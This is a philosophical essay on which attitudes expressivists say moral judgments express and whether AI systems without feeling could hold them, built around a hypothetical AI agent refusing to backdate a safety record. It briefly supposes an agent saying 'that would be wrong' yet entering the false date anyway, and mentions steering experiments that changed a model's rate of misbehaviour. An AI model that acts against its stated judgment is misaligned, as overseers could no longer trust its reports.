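# Which attitudes expressivists take moral judgments to express, and whether AI systems without feeling could have them

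## What expressivism claims and what it would mean for a machine to lack feeling

Expressivism is a view in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they make moral judgments. Expressivists hold that a sentence such as "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude of the speaker's rather than describing a moral fact. The attitude is closer to disapproval or intention than to belief, and it explains what the sentence means. The idea goes back to the 1920s and 1930s, and its defenders have never agreed on which attitude moral judgments express. A. J. Ayer thought it was an emotion. Allan Gibbard first proposed the acceptance of norms and later a kind of planning, and C. L. Stevenson, Simon Blackburn and Mark Schroeder proposed others.

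AI systems now routinely produce moral sentences, and whether they also make moral judgments depends partly on which of these candidates is correct. A system that cannot feel makes no moral judgments if such judgments are feelings, however good its moral prose, but it might still make them if they are more like plans.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its maintenance files. A safety inspection took place a week after the legal deadline, and a manager tells the agent to backdate the record. The agent replies, "That would be wrong." The agent might believe that backdating has the property of being wrong, much as it might believe that the file has twelve pages. It might be reporting that it disapproves. It might instead be expressing disapproval, an intention to refuse, or its acceptance of a rule against falsifying records. Or it might have no attitude at all, and the reply might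 just be the kind of text that tends to follow such a request.

### A claim about language and a claim about the mind

Expressivism combines two claims, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls psychological non-cognitivism and semantic ideationalism. The first is that moral sentences express non-cognitive states of mind, which do not function to represent how things are. The second is that these states give the sentences their meanings. Ayer and Stevenson shared the first claim, but they agreed about meaning only in denying that moral sentences state propositions that could be true or false. Later expressivists added the second claim.

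Most of the debate over expressivism has been about language. Someone can say "if backdating the record would be wrong, then getting a colleague to backdate it would be wrong" without disapproving of backdating, yet "wrong" seems to have the same meaning there as in the agent's reply. Peter Geach pressed this objection in 1965, and expressivists have worked on it since.

The question about machines depends more on the claim about the mind. In *Expressivism, Moral Psychology and Direction of Fit*, Núñez argues that expressivists cannot just name the state, for example as "disapproval". They must also explain what the state is in a way that accounts for what moral judgments do. For instance, moral judgments can put people in disagreement, and not every attitude does this. Two people disagree if one believes that the inspection was late and the other believes that it was not, but not if one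 merely doubts that it was late and the other doubts that it was not.

Cognitivists reject the claim about the mind. They hold that moral sentences express beliefs and can be true or false, so the agent's reply, if it is a judgment at all, expresses a belief about backdating. A cognitivist need not think there are any moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* classifies error theorists as cognitivists, since they think that moral sentences express beliefs, all of them false. Expressivists and cognitivists have also moved closer together. Many expressivists now accept calling a moral sentence true, provided that "it is true that backdating is wrong" adds nothing of substance to "backdating is wrong", and hybrid theorists hold that the sentence expresses both a belief and a non-cognitive attitude.

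Expressivism differs from the view that speakers report their own attitudes. On that view, "that would be wrong" means something like "I disapprove of that", which states a fact about the speaker and therefore expresses a belief. But a person who boos expresses dislike without stating that she has it, and some expressivists think that moral sentences work in much the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two objections that Stevenson made to the reporting view. First, if the agent reports that it disapproves of backdating and the manager reports that he does not, both reports can be true, and the two have not disagreed about backdating. Second, if wrongness were a matter of people's attitudes, one could settle moral questions by introspection or by a popular vote.

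The comparison with booing is loose, though, because sentences can express attitudes in many ways. "It is ten o'clock already" can express impatience, but impatience is not part of what the sentence means. Expressivists therefore need a stricter relation, in which the conventions of the language link a sentence to an attitude. A speaker can then use the sentence without having the attitude. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Richard Joyce, a person who apologises without feeling sorry has still apologised.

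The English sentence "That would be wrong" conventionally expresses the same attitude no matter who or what produces it. An expressivist can accept this and still deny that an AI agent that produces the sentence has made a moral judgment, since making the judgment requires having the attitude.

### Belief, desire and feeling

A traditional scheme divides mental states into the cognitive, the conative and the affective. The manager in the example has all three kinds. He believes that the inspection was late, which is a cognitive state. He wants the regulator to see an earlier date, which is a conative state that moves him to make the world match what he wants. He also dreads the fine, which is an affective state, meaning a feeling or a disposition to have feelings in certain circumstances.

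Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) contains the standard illustration of the difference between believing and wanting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives it in brief. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what is in his basket. Both end up with a list of groceries. If the shopper finds that his list and his basket differ, he changes what is in the basket; if the detective finds a difference, he changes his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, because when it fails to match the world the fault lies with the belief. A desire or an intention is like the shopper's, because the mismatch is a reason to do something about the world. (The idea has critics: Frost (2012) calls it hopeless, and thinks that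 it misreads Anscombe.)

An inspection record, like a detective's list, is supposed to match what happened. If its date differs from the day of the inspection, the record should be corrected. The manager wishes the inspection had taken place on time, which is a wish about the world. Because it is too late to grant that wish, he asks the agent to falsify the record.

Philosophers often define non-cognitive states by the shopper's direction of fit. Núñez points out that this is misleading because it leaves out affective states. The manager's dread, for example, does not aim to bring anything about. It may make him act, as fear and disgust make people recoil from things, but a motive to recoil is not yet an aim to bring about a particular state of affairs. So an expressivist who says that moral judgments are non-cognitive has not yet said whether they are more like wanting or more like dread.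 Núñez thinks they cannot be conative, and he allows for mixtures and for states that are not cognitive, conative or affective.

People who judge that they ought to do something are ordinarily moved, at least a little, to do it. Expressivists explain this by taking the judgment itself to be a motivating state. Many also accept David Hume's idea that belief alone never moves anyone to act. On that view, a judgment that moves people must be either something other than a belief or a belief combined with something else.

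### How a language model comes about and how researchers study it

The agent in the example runs on a large language model, which is an artificial neural network made of simple units whose connections have adjustable numerical strengths, called weights. Developers make a language model in two stages, as Millière and Buckner describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). In pretraining, the network goes through a body of text, often trillions of words long, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample requests with suitable answers, and then on people's rankings of rival answers, so that it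 comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Either stage of training could account for the agent's reply. People have written many refusals like it, and the people who rank answers presumably prefer an assistant that will not falsify safety records. But we cannot tell from the training objective whether the agent has an attitude towards backdating. Concluding that it has none because it merely predicts words is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training, which optimises the model for more than prediction. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped human beings to reproduce, but it does not follow that reproducing is all they do. Rejecting the inference does not show that the agent has an attitude, either.

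Researchers therefore look inside the trained model. The model turns each token in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network then revises using the surrounding words. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect information in the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

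Millière and Buckner report experiments of this second kind. When researchers erased information about singular and plural, models became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Another team trained a model only on transcripts of the board game Othello, and later work showed that researchers could use probes to read the board position from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to flip one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Steering is a similar intervention. The researcher adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, such as one associated with fear, and observes how the model's behaviour changes.

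Probe results need extra care when they concern attitudes. Suppose a probe detects "disapproval" in the agent's activations as it reads the manager's request. The activations may represent the fact that people disapprove of such requests, which a model could represent without disapproving of anything.

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, databases and often memory, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The agent in the example can open the inspection record, enter a date and send messages. It could in principle write "that would be wrong" and then enter the false date anyway, so its use of the tools is evidence separate from its words. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Millière and Buckner, the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly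 unrelated to whether the final answer is correct.

### Two senses of "affectless"

The claim that machines have no feelings can mean two things, because an emotion has both a functional role and a felt side. Its functional role is what typically causes it and what it typically causes, whatever it is made of. Threats typically cause fear, and fear typically draws attention to the threat, speeds up the heart and creates a desire to get away. The felt side, or phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be afraid. Philosophers dispute whether a state could play the whole role of fear without being felt. The two are at least different things to look for, and an experimenter can test for the functional role much more directly than for felt experience.

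A system is affectless in the weak sense if it has no felt emotion. It then also lacks any disposition to feel, such as the standing anger of a person who is asleep but would seethe if someone woke her and mentioned her brother. A system is affectless in the strong sense if it has neither felt emotion nor any state that works as an emotion does. A database that rejects every inspection date earlier than today's would block the manager's request, and it is affectless in the strong sense. Whatever is affectless in the strong sense is affectless in the weak sense too, but the reverse does not hold. (Whether a being that feels nothing can still *want* anything is a separate dispute.)

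Current language models are probably affectless in the weak sense. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that these models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think that consciousness depends on living, metabolising bodies, which would rule out any silicon system. Others think that a machine could be conscious in principle, but that current models lack features that the leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. On this second view, later systems might have those features. In a survey of American adults, however, 67% attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

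The strong sense is harder to apply, for example to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns in its activations that correspond to emotion concepts. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering the model with these patterns changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. The researchers concluded that the model has "functional emotions" but did not claim that it feels them. If they are right and the model feels nothing, it is affectless only in the weak sense.

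Critics have challenged both the decoding and the steering evidence for functional emotions. The experiments in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the decoding result using only averaged word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that encode which words tend to appear together. So decoding an emotion concept from a model's activations does not by itself show much. That criticism does not affect the steering results, which concern what the patterns do, but Goldenberg (2026) objects to those too in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. An emotion in an animal reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation all at once, whereas Claude's patterns, he argues, adjust its output without any such reorganisation. How much reorganisation a state must produce to function as an emotion is partly a question of where to draw the line, and a model could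 fall on either side of it.

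## The feelings and attitudes of Ayer and Stevenson

Feeling is the oldest of the main candidates for what moral judgments express. Ayer arrived at it by elimination in chapter 6 of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a sentence tells us something about the world only if experience could count for or against it, and moral sentences looked like an exception. He rejected translating them into sentences about what people approve of, because a person can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. He rejected translations into sentences about happiness on similar grounds. He also refused to appeal to an intuition of moral facts, since people's intuitions conflict and nobody has a test for deciding between them. He concluded that moral words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence.

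According to Ayer, if I tell you "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", the only fact I state is that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. Ayer holds that the general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact. He compares it to writing "Stealing money!!", where the shape and thickness of the exclamation marks show, by convention, that the writer feels a special sort of moral disapproval.

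Ayer calls showing a feeling in this way "evincing" it, and his example is boredom. People can evince boredom through tone and gestures while talking about something else, without saying that they are bored. They can also say "I am bored" in a bored voice, which both reports the feeling and shows it. If moral words show a feeling without reporting it, the manager could not contradict the agent's "That would be wrong" by proving that the agent does not disapprove of backdating, because the agent never said that it did.

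People also use moral words to arouse feelings and prompt action, with varying force. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to a command, "you ought to" is milder, and "it is good to" is hardly more than a suggestion. Ayer therefore explains the meaning of a moral word by both the feelings people ordinarily take it to express and the responses it is used to provoke.

On Ayer's account, if one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, neither has stated anything, so they have not contradicted each other. G. E. Moore had argued that the reporting view must be wrong because people plainly do dispute about values. Ayer conceded that this argument, if it worked, would refute his own view too, but he denied that such disputes ever happen. He thought people really argue about the facts, such as someone's motives, the effects of an act, or the special circumstances. The agent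 might point out that the next inspector will rely on the false date, which may persuade the manager if he already disapproves of putting people at risk. If he does not, Ayer thought, no arguments are left, only praise and abuse.

Ayer says little about the feeling itself. He leaves it to psychologists to describe the different feelings that different moral words express. He also does not spell out whether a person must be having the feeling at the moment of judgment, which is an important question.

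### Judging without a pang

Much of what Ayer writes suggests that a moral judgment expresses an occurrent feeling, one the speaker has at the time. The horrified tone he describes shows what she is feeling as she speaks, and he likens moral sentences to cries of pain, which people utter while in pain. So suppose that a moral judgment does require the speaker to feel disapproval as she makes it.

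A historian who has read hundreds of accounts of massacres may calmly judge that one in the thirteenth century was wrong. Such cases are common. Alston, in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments*, observes that people can make moral judgments dispassionately, without feeling even indignation, which is about as suitable a feeling as any. On the occurrent reading, the historian has made no moral judgment. A defender could say that her feeling is too faint to notice. But the strength of a feeling does not track the strength of the judgment. She may be far more certain that the massacre was wrong than that her neighbour was wrong to park across her drive, even though only the neighbour makes her angry.

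Habitual speech causes more trouble for the occurrent reading. A safety trainer who has given the same talk four hundred times tells new staff that falsifying records is wrong. His mind is elsewhere, but he means it, and he would be appalled to catch a trainee doing it. The manager assures the regulator that backdating is wrong while planning to do it. Neither man feels disapproval as he speaks, so the occurrent reading cannot distinguish the trainer's sincere judgment from the manager's lie.

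The manager's lie is easy to explain, since a sentence can conventionally express an attitude that the speaker lacks. Alston treats the convention as a rule that requires the speaker to have the attitude, and the manager breaks it. But this doesn't help the occurrent reading with the trainer, because he would also be breaking the rule if it required a pang at the time of speaking.

The obvious solution is to replace the passing feeling with a standing attitude. Ayer moved toward this view in *On the Analysis of Moral Judgements* (1949), but Stevenson had already built a theory on attitudes.

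### Stevenson's emotive meaning

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson began with three requirements for an account of "good". He based his objections to the reporting view on two of them, that people must be able to disagree about whether a thing is good and that scientific method alone must not settle the question. He also required that a person who recognises a thing as good thereby become more inclined to act in its favour, which he called the "magnetism" of goodness. He thought the main use of moral sentences is to change people's attitudes rather than describe them, and he compared the difference to that between irrigating a desert and describing it.

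Moral words can do this because they have emotive meaning. Stevenson defined emotive meaning as a word's tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce affective responses in people and to result from them. This tendency is difficult to change, so it would be hard to express merriment by saying "alas". It also differs from a speaker's purpose on a given occasion. A man who calls a woman of 59 an "old maid" without meaning to offend her will still do so, though "elderly spinster" would have described her equally well.

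In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson developed the idea by comparing emotive meaning to coffee's power to stimulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains. Coffee keeps this power even though the same cup affects a tired drinker and a rested one differently. Similarly, "Hooray!" keeps its emotive meaning when somebody says it with little emotion, and "wrong" can mean the same thing whether the trainer or the manager says it.

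Stevenson offered "I approve of this; do so as well" as a working model of "This is good", and "I disapprove of that; do so as well" as a model of "That would be wrong." He knew these models were rough. People cannot start disapproving of something just because someone orders them to, and moral talk usually influences them less directly. The command also makes the speaker sound intent on converting others, when she may be willing to change her own mind. And "I disapprove", taken as a report, suggests that fully defending a moral claim would require evidence that the speaker really disapproves.

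The model does make plain the speaker's state of mind, which is an attitude. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, describes an attitude as any psychological disposition of being for or against something. This includes love, hatred, wants, purposes and preferences. Because an attitude is a disposition, people can have one while nothing in particular is going through their minds.

To show how an attitude differs from a belief, Stevenson imagined a chess expert who makes a weak opening move against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or he may want to go easy on his opponent. His choice of opening will vary with how much he wants to win if his beliefs stay the same, and with his beliefs if his desire to win stays the same. Stevenson thus distinguishes the two states by the different ways they affect what a person does.

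### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in attitude, where two attitudes cannot both be satisfied, from disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true. Suppose two men are planning to have dinner together, and one wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes. They may agree about the food, the prices and everything else about the restaurant, but they disagree in attitude because their preferences conflict and each is trying to change the other's. Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes. If you think that most voters will support a new tax and I think that they won't, we disagree about a fact, and we may both be in favour of the tax.

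This gives Stevenson a better reply to Moore than Ayer had. He can accept that people argue about values and explain this as a clash of attitudes. The manager and the agent could both know exactly when the inspection took place and still disagree, if the manager favors the false date and the agent opposes it.

Facts matter in such disputes because they can change attitudes. In Stevenson's example, a union demands higher wages and the company refuses. What the company paid fifty years ago is irrelevant, because learning it would be unlikely to change either side's attitude. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the argument ends, even if the two sides never agree about the cost of living. Stevenson's idea of a reason is the weak point. In *Ethics and Language* he counts as a reason any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes, valid or not. That makes it hard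 to distinguish a good reason from one that merely changes attitudes.

Stevenson usually adds that neither party to a disagreement is content to leave the other's attitude alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Michael Ridge's objection that two people can disagree without knowing of each other. It replies on Stevenson's behalf that attitudes that cannot both be satisfied are enough for people to be in disagreement, while the wish to change the other person's mind belongs to having a disagreement, which is something people do. Stevenson seems to have seen this distinction, since he mentions people who are too timid or too aloof to make an issue of their differences.

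### What dispositions explain and what they cost

The calm historian disapproves of the massacre because of what she would do and feel in other circumstances. This raises a small problem because Stevenson ties attitudes to hindering or assisting their objects, and nobody can hinder a massacre that ended seven centuries ago. Alston deals with a similar problem by pointing out that someone who likes figs tends to bring about situations in which she eats them, rather than to assist the figs. The historian's disapproval can likewise be directed at a kind of act, and she may tend to oppose acts of that kind wherever people might still commit them.

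Appealing to a disposition correctly distinguishes habitual speech from insincere speech. The trainer has the disposition even while he thinks about lunch, but the manager lacks it when he reassures the regulator.

Attitudes are harder to detect if they are dispositions. Alston notes that someone may have a disposition and never act on it, because stronger dispositions may get in the way every time. A clerk could disapprove of false records for his whole career and still falsify one every week out of fear. That seems realistic, but it means that a single refusal or act of compliance is weak evidence of a person's attitude. Stevenson admitted that the dispositions are too complicated to specify in full.

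Moral judgments are also less like cries of pain if they express standing tendencies, because a cry expresses something happening at that moment. Stevenson can still say that attitudes are among the typical causes of people's moral words, but this connection is looser than the one Ayer suggested.

Some philosophers will object that dispositions are too superficial, because they tell us what a being would do, not what happens inside it. Stevenson gives every disposition a basis, as coffee's chemistry is the basis of its power to stimulate, but he puts no limit on what the basis of an attitude may be. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a more recent view of this kind in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*. He argues that to have an attitude is mainly to fit, well enough, the pattern that ordinary people associate with it, rather than to have a particular content stored inside or some other deep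 structure.

Stevenson's category of attitudes is also very wide. It includes a preference for one cheese over another, so he reintroduced feelings to distinguish moral disapproval from dislike.

### Whether an attitude must include a tendency to feel

Alston quotes a passage on moral attitudes from *Ethics and Language*, in which Stevenson treats an attitude as a disposition both to act in certain ways and to have certain feelings. A person who morally disapproves of some conduct may feel indignant or shocked when others engage in it, and guilty when he does so himself. If he merely dislikes it, he may be only displeased or annoyed. Satris (1987), in *Emotive meaning*, accordingly explains Stevenson's word "emotive" as "conative-affective", which covers both wanting and feeling. Another passage that Alston quotes mentions only responses that hinder or assist the attitude's object, so on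 that passage alone, an attitude need not involve feelings.

Most of Stevenson's theory does not depend on feelings. His example of a disagreement over dinner requires only preferences that cannot both be satisfied. The magnetism he attributes to goodness is a tendency to act. The chess expert's wish to be kind shows in his moves, whether or not he feels anything while making them.

Feelings matter more in Stevenson's account of persuasion. He describes a sympathetic woman arguing for public relief to a colder man who accepts all the same facts. She may express her feelings so movingly that he becomes sympathetic too. But this concerns how people spread attitudes, and an indifferent speechwriter might have the same effect. Stevenson gave the strongest reason for keeping feelings in the definition, which is that they help distinguish moral disapproval from dislike.

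The question is hard to settle from human examples because the two kinds of disposition usually occur together. Alston points out that someone who does what she can to be liked will probably be pleased when people like her. He agrees with Stevenson that both dispositions are necessary. But their occurring together does not show that both are parts of the attitude, since one could simply accompany the other.

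Schwitzgebel's approach allows for a middle position. Moore and Botterill (2023), who reject his account of belief, note in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that he adds phenomenal responses to the older dispositional view. If the pattern for disapproval also includes feelings, a being that did everything a disapproving person does but felt nothing would partly fit it. There may then be no sharp answer to whether a partial fit is enough to count as disapproval.

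A tendency to act against something could take the place of feeling in disapproval, but a tendency to influence others cannot. A poster can turn people against false records without disapproving of anything, and Stevenson's timid people keep their disapproval to themselves.

### The conditions for each state

On the occurrent reading of Ayer, a being morally disapproves of an act, such as backdating a safety record, only while it feels that disapproval. A capacity for the feeling, or a tendency to have it on other occasions, is not enough. To voice a moral judgment sincerely, the being must also express the feeling in words that people conventionally use to express it.

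On Stevenson's fuller account, a being morally disapproves of backdating if it tends both to act against backdating and to feel indignation or shock when others do it, and guilt when it does so itself. Neither tendency has to be active at the time of the judgment, and other tendencies may outweigh both. Stevenson writes of experiencing feelings, so accepting states that merely work as indignation and guilt do would amend his account.

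The reduced version keeps only the tendency to act. It still requires more than a fixed response to a request, because what the being does must depend on its beliefs as well as its attitude, as the chess expert's moves do. Other things being equal, a being that is against false records will refuse to enter a date it believes is false, but will enter the same date if it comes to believe the date is correct. A being that meets this condition is against false records in Stevenson's broad sense, in which one can also be against a restaurant.

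## Blackburn's sentiments and attitudes about attitudes

On the reduced version of Stevenson's account, being against false records is the same sort of state as being against a restaurant. Simon Blackburn allows for a difference by holding that attitudes can be about other attitudes. A person who thinks backdating is wrong is against backdating and also against other people's indifference to it. In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn (1998) makes this part of a general theory of human motivation, in which ethics grows out of the emotions and motives it serves to control.

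### Quasi-realism

Blackburn's wider project is quasi-realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* treats as a programme rather than a position. The quasi-realist starts from the view that moral sentences express attitudes and tries to earn the right to talk as moral realists do, for example to say that moral sentences are true. The fast track deals with truth all at once by relying on the thin notion of truth that many expressivists accept. Anyone entitled to say that backdating is wrong may then add that this is true, and most other realist talk follows. The slow track takes each way of talking separately and asks what attitude a speaker could be using it to express. For instance, Blackburn interprets "backdating would be wrong even if everyone approved of it", which sounds like a claim about a mind-independent fact, as another moral judgment.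 The speaker imagines a company where everyone approves of backdating, and she disapproves of the backdating there.

If the programme succeeds, it is hard to say what quasi-realists and realists still disagree about. Sinclair, in *Recent Work in Expressivism*, reports that Blackburn thinks the difference is psychological. Moral judgments may be beliefs in a thin sense, but not in the full sense in which the manager believes that the inspection was late. Quasi-realism therefore still needs an account of the attitude that moral judgments express, and it does not supply one, since Gibbard has carried out a similar programme using plans.

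### The staircase

Blackburn describes a staircase of practical and emotional ascent. The higher people climb, the more they demand of others in their attitude to some kind of conduct.

The lowest level is a bare preference. Suppose the agent prefers to enter the true date rather than the false one, much as it might prefer one date format to another. It gives way if the manager insists, and it has no objection when someone else enters the false date.

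Hostility to the act ranks above bare preference. At this level, the agent is against backdating, whoever does it. It refuses the manager's request and would try to stop a colleague it noticed opening the file to change the date. In people, such hostility usually comes with anger, disgust or contempt.

At a higher level, the agent also wants others to share its hostility to backdating. Suppose the manager withdraws his request because he is afraid of an audit. That satisfies an agent that is only hostile to backdating, because the record will stay accurate. But an agent that also wants the manager to oppose backdating will keep talking to him about the people who will rely on the inspection, because he would still falsify the record if he were sure he wouldn't be caught.

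At a still higher level, the agent is hostile to people who do not share its attitude. The deputy manager has never falsified anything, but he shrugs when he hears about the request. The agent opposes his indifference and might stop accepting his signature on other records. It could even become hostile to a director who cares about accurate records herself but tolerates the deputy.

Sinclair's summary places the word "wrong" near the top of the scale. To think that something is wrong is, roughly, to disapprove of it and of those who don't disapprove of it. That would explain why "that would be wrong" sounds more insistent than "I'd rather not". But Blackburn does not draw a line where morality begins. Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, quotes him as doubting that a strict definition of the moral attitude is worth seeking.

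Tolerant people are a difficulty for Sinclair's formula. A vegetarian may think that eating meat is wrong and have nothing against her friends who see no harm in it. Blackburn could say that she has stopped at a lower stage, or that she still feels hostility but her affection for her friends outweighs it. *Practical Expressivism, Expression, and Quasi-Realism* outlines a related view that replaces hostility with insistence. On that view, someone who makes a moral judgment is prepared to defend her attitude and to insist that others accept it. Her insistence is sincere if it fits her own views about how people ought to form moral attitudes. The vegetarian could meet that condition without thinking less of her friends.

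Climbing the staircase requires more understanding, but it does not obviously require more feeling. Blackburn allows that a guard dog can be angry with an intruder. The dog has the emotion, but it presumably cannot be angry with the neighbours for being indifferent to intruders, because it cannot think about other people's attitudes. Hostility to the deputy seems to be the same kind of state as hostility to backdating, with a different object. If hostility to an act requires feeling, then so does hostility to people who are indifferent to it, and if it doesn't, nothing further up the staircase seems to add that requirement.

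### Holding a value

Blackburn also uses attitudes about one's own attitudes to explain what it is to hold a value. On his account, a person's values are the concerns that she is also concerned to keep. To hold a value is to have a fairly fixed attitude that one identifies with, and a person identifies with an attitude if she is "set to resist change, or set to feel pain when concerns are not met".

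A smoker may badly want a cigarette and still be glad to take a pill that would end the craving. An honest clerk would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to false records, even if it made his working life easier. The clerk's concern is therefore a value, unlike the smoker's craving. Resisting change must mean more than being hard to change, because cravings and read-only database settings are hard to change too. The clerk also wants to go on caring about accurate records, which is a second concern directed at the first.

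Taken literally, Blackburn's "or" makes feeling optional. On that reading, a being that protected its concern for accurate records but felt no pain at false ones would still count as valuing accurate records, because it would satisfy one of the two alternatives. However, people also use "or" to list the signs of a single condition. A doctor who says that flu patients cough or run a fever is describing how flu usually shows itself, without saying what would count as flu in a creature that could do neither. Blackburn may likewise be describing how valuing shows itself in human beings, who can do both.

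The two alternatives also concern different things, since resisting change protects the attitude, while the pain is about the world. A man who would never give up his concern for the poor but is not bothered by poverty seems more attached to being a caring person than to the poor. So resistance to change is not enough by itself. Pain at the sight of poverty would supply what is missing, but a steady tendency to do something about poverty might supply it just as well, and Blackburn's account already includes that tendency if concerns are motivating states. The wording therefore leaves room for a being that values things without feeling, though it does not show that Blackburn had one in mind.

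### Colourless controls and the role of sentiment

The passage most favourable to the idea of a moral judge without emotion comes early in *Ruling Passions*, and Björnsson and McPherson quote it in full in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*. Blackburn writes that an ethic may show itself in disdain rather than anger, or in "colourless administrative controls on conduct" rather than in public displays of emotion. For example, a regulator's staff might reject a falsified record, fine the company and bar the manager from signing anything for a year, all without raising their voices.

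Sinclair says that modern expressivists generally no longer think the moral attitude has a distinctive feel. They usually treat it as a practical stance, such as a disposition to act in ways that one believes will promote something, and such a stance can be as calm as any belief. Hostility can be calm too. Björnsson and McPherson count it as mild hostility when someone is merely disposed to withhold a kindness or to stop cooperating, as the agent does when it no longer accepts the deputy's signature. Harold reports Blackburn's argument that neither guilt nor shame is necessary for moral judgment, since a person could make a moral judgment against guilt itself because she thinks it cruel or useless. Harold thinks the argument also applies to other emotions.

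This does not show that someone without emotions could make moral judgments. Blackburn contrasts colourless controls with emotional *displays*, so the staff in the regulator's office may have strong feelings that they keep to themselves. The argument about guilt shows at most that no particular emotion is necessary, and judging may still require some emotion. Someone who gave up guilt and shame might still judge out of sympathy or anger.

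There is also good evidence for the opposing reading, on which all moral attitudes depend on sentiment. In the same passage, Blackburn explains that the moral attitude is so hard to define because our emotional and motivational natures take many forms. The colourless controls are thus one form that an emotional creature's ethics can take. Björnsson and McPherson also point to a later suggestion in the book, that various states of mind count as moral because they developed out of a more basic attitude or in reaction to it. The staff's routine would then be moral because it developed from something like anger at people who falsify records.

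Blackburn's projectivism is a theory about what causes moral experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Jane sees two youths hurting a cat, disapproves, and projects this emotion onto what she sees, so the act seems to her to have the quality of being impermissible. Blackburn therefore thinks the emotion explains the thought of wrongness, not the other way round.

But a claim about where judgments come from is weaker than a claim about what they are. The encyclopedia notes that even if an emotion is central to the causal story, it does not follow that the emotion is the judgment. The suggestion about descent also leaves open whose history matters. If a judge's calm attitudes must have grown out of her own earlier feelings, a being that has never felt anything cannot qualify. If they may descend from the feelings of the people who built up the practice, a newcomer without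 feelings might take the practice over from them. Björnsson and McPherson doubt that descent matters at all, since we could apparently disagree about what is wrong with a society whose attitudes had a quite different origin. (They also charge that Blackburn's account lets in too much without some such restriction.)

The opposing reading is probably right about how Blackburn thinks human beings come to have an ethic. It is less convincing as a claim that everyone who makes moral judgments must have a feeling or be disposed to have one. Blackburn says that an ethic can work through disdain or through administration, and he never clearly adds that requirement.

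### Attitudes and moral inference

Blackburn had an earlier use for attitudes about attitudes, which was to answer Geach's objection about "if" sentences. His idea was that someone who says "if backdating the record would be wrong, then getting a colleague to backdate it would be wrong" disapproves of a *combination* of attitudes, namely disapproving of backdating while not disapproving of getting a colleague to do it. He writes "B!" for disapproval, and puts bars around an attitude when it is the object of another attitude. Harold uses this notation and goes through an argument of the same form about lying. For backdating, it would run roughly as follows:

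- B!(backdating)
- B!(|B!(backdating)| without |B!(getting a colleague to backdate)|)
- Therefore, B!(getting a colleague to backdate)

Someone who has the first two attitudes and lacks the third has the combination she disapproves of. Her attitudes clash, and she has to change one of them. She could start to disapprove of getting a colleague to backdate the record, but she could also stop disapproving of backdating.

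The main objection to Blackburn's account is that it attributes the wrong kind of fault to a woman who accepts the two premises of a valid moral argument but rejects its conclusion. On his account, she is at fault because she is doing something she disapproves of. But the same is true of a man who breaks a promise despite disapproving of breaking promises, and he may be weak or a hypocrite, but he has not made a mistake in logic. Her mistake looks just like that of someone who accepts that the report was late if the inspection was, accepts that the inspection was late, and denies that the report was late.

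Blackburn later explained such sentences in terms of commitments, which include both beliefs and attitudes. As Sinclair describes it, someone who asserts the conditional commits herself to disapproving of getting a colleague to backdate the record if she comes to disapprove of backdating it. In reply to the objection, Blackburn says that logic is only our way of keeping track of which combinations of commitments are intelligible. On his view, a logical mistake consists in making oneself unintelligible, as a person does when she accepts the premises and denies the conclusion. Sinclair defends the reply by pointing out that ordinary people can see that such a person has gone wrong, but it is far from obvious that they have a richer theory of how.

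The reply is hard to accept as it stands, because people can be unintelligible without being inconsistent. "The inspection was late, but I don't believe that it was" is a baffling thing to say, although both halves could be true. Blackburn therefore needs some way to distinguish logical inconsistency from other kinds of unintelligibility. Negation is a further problem for the account, and it is the one that Schroeder's theory addresses.

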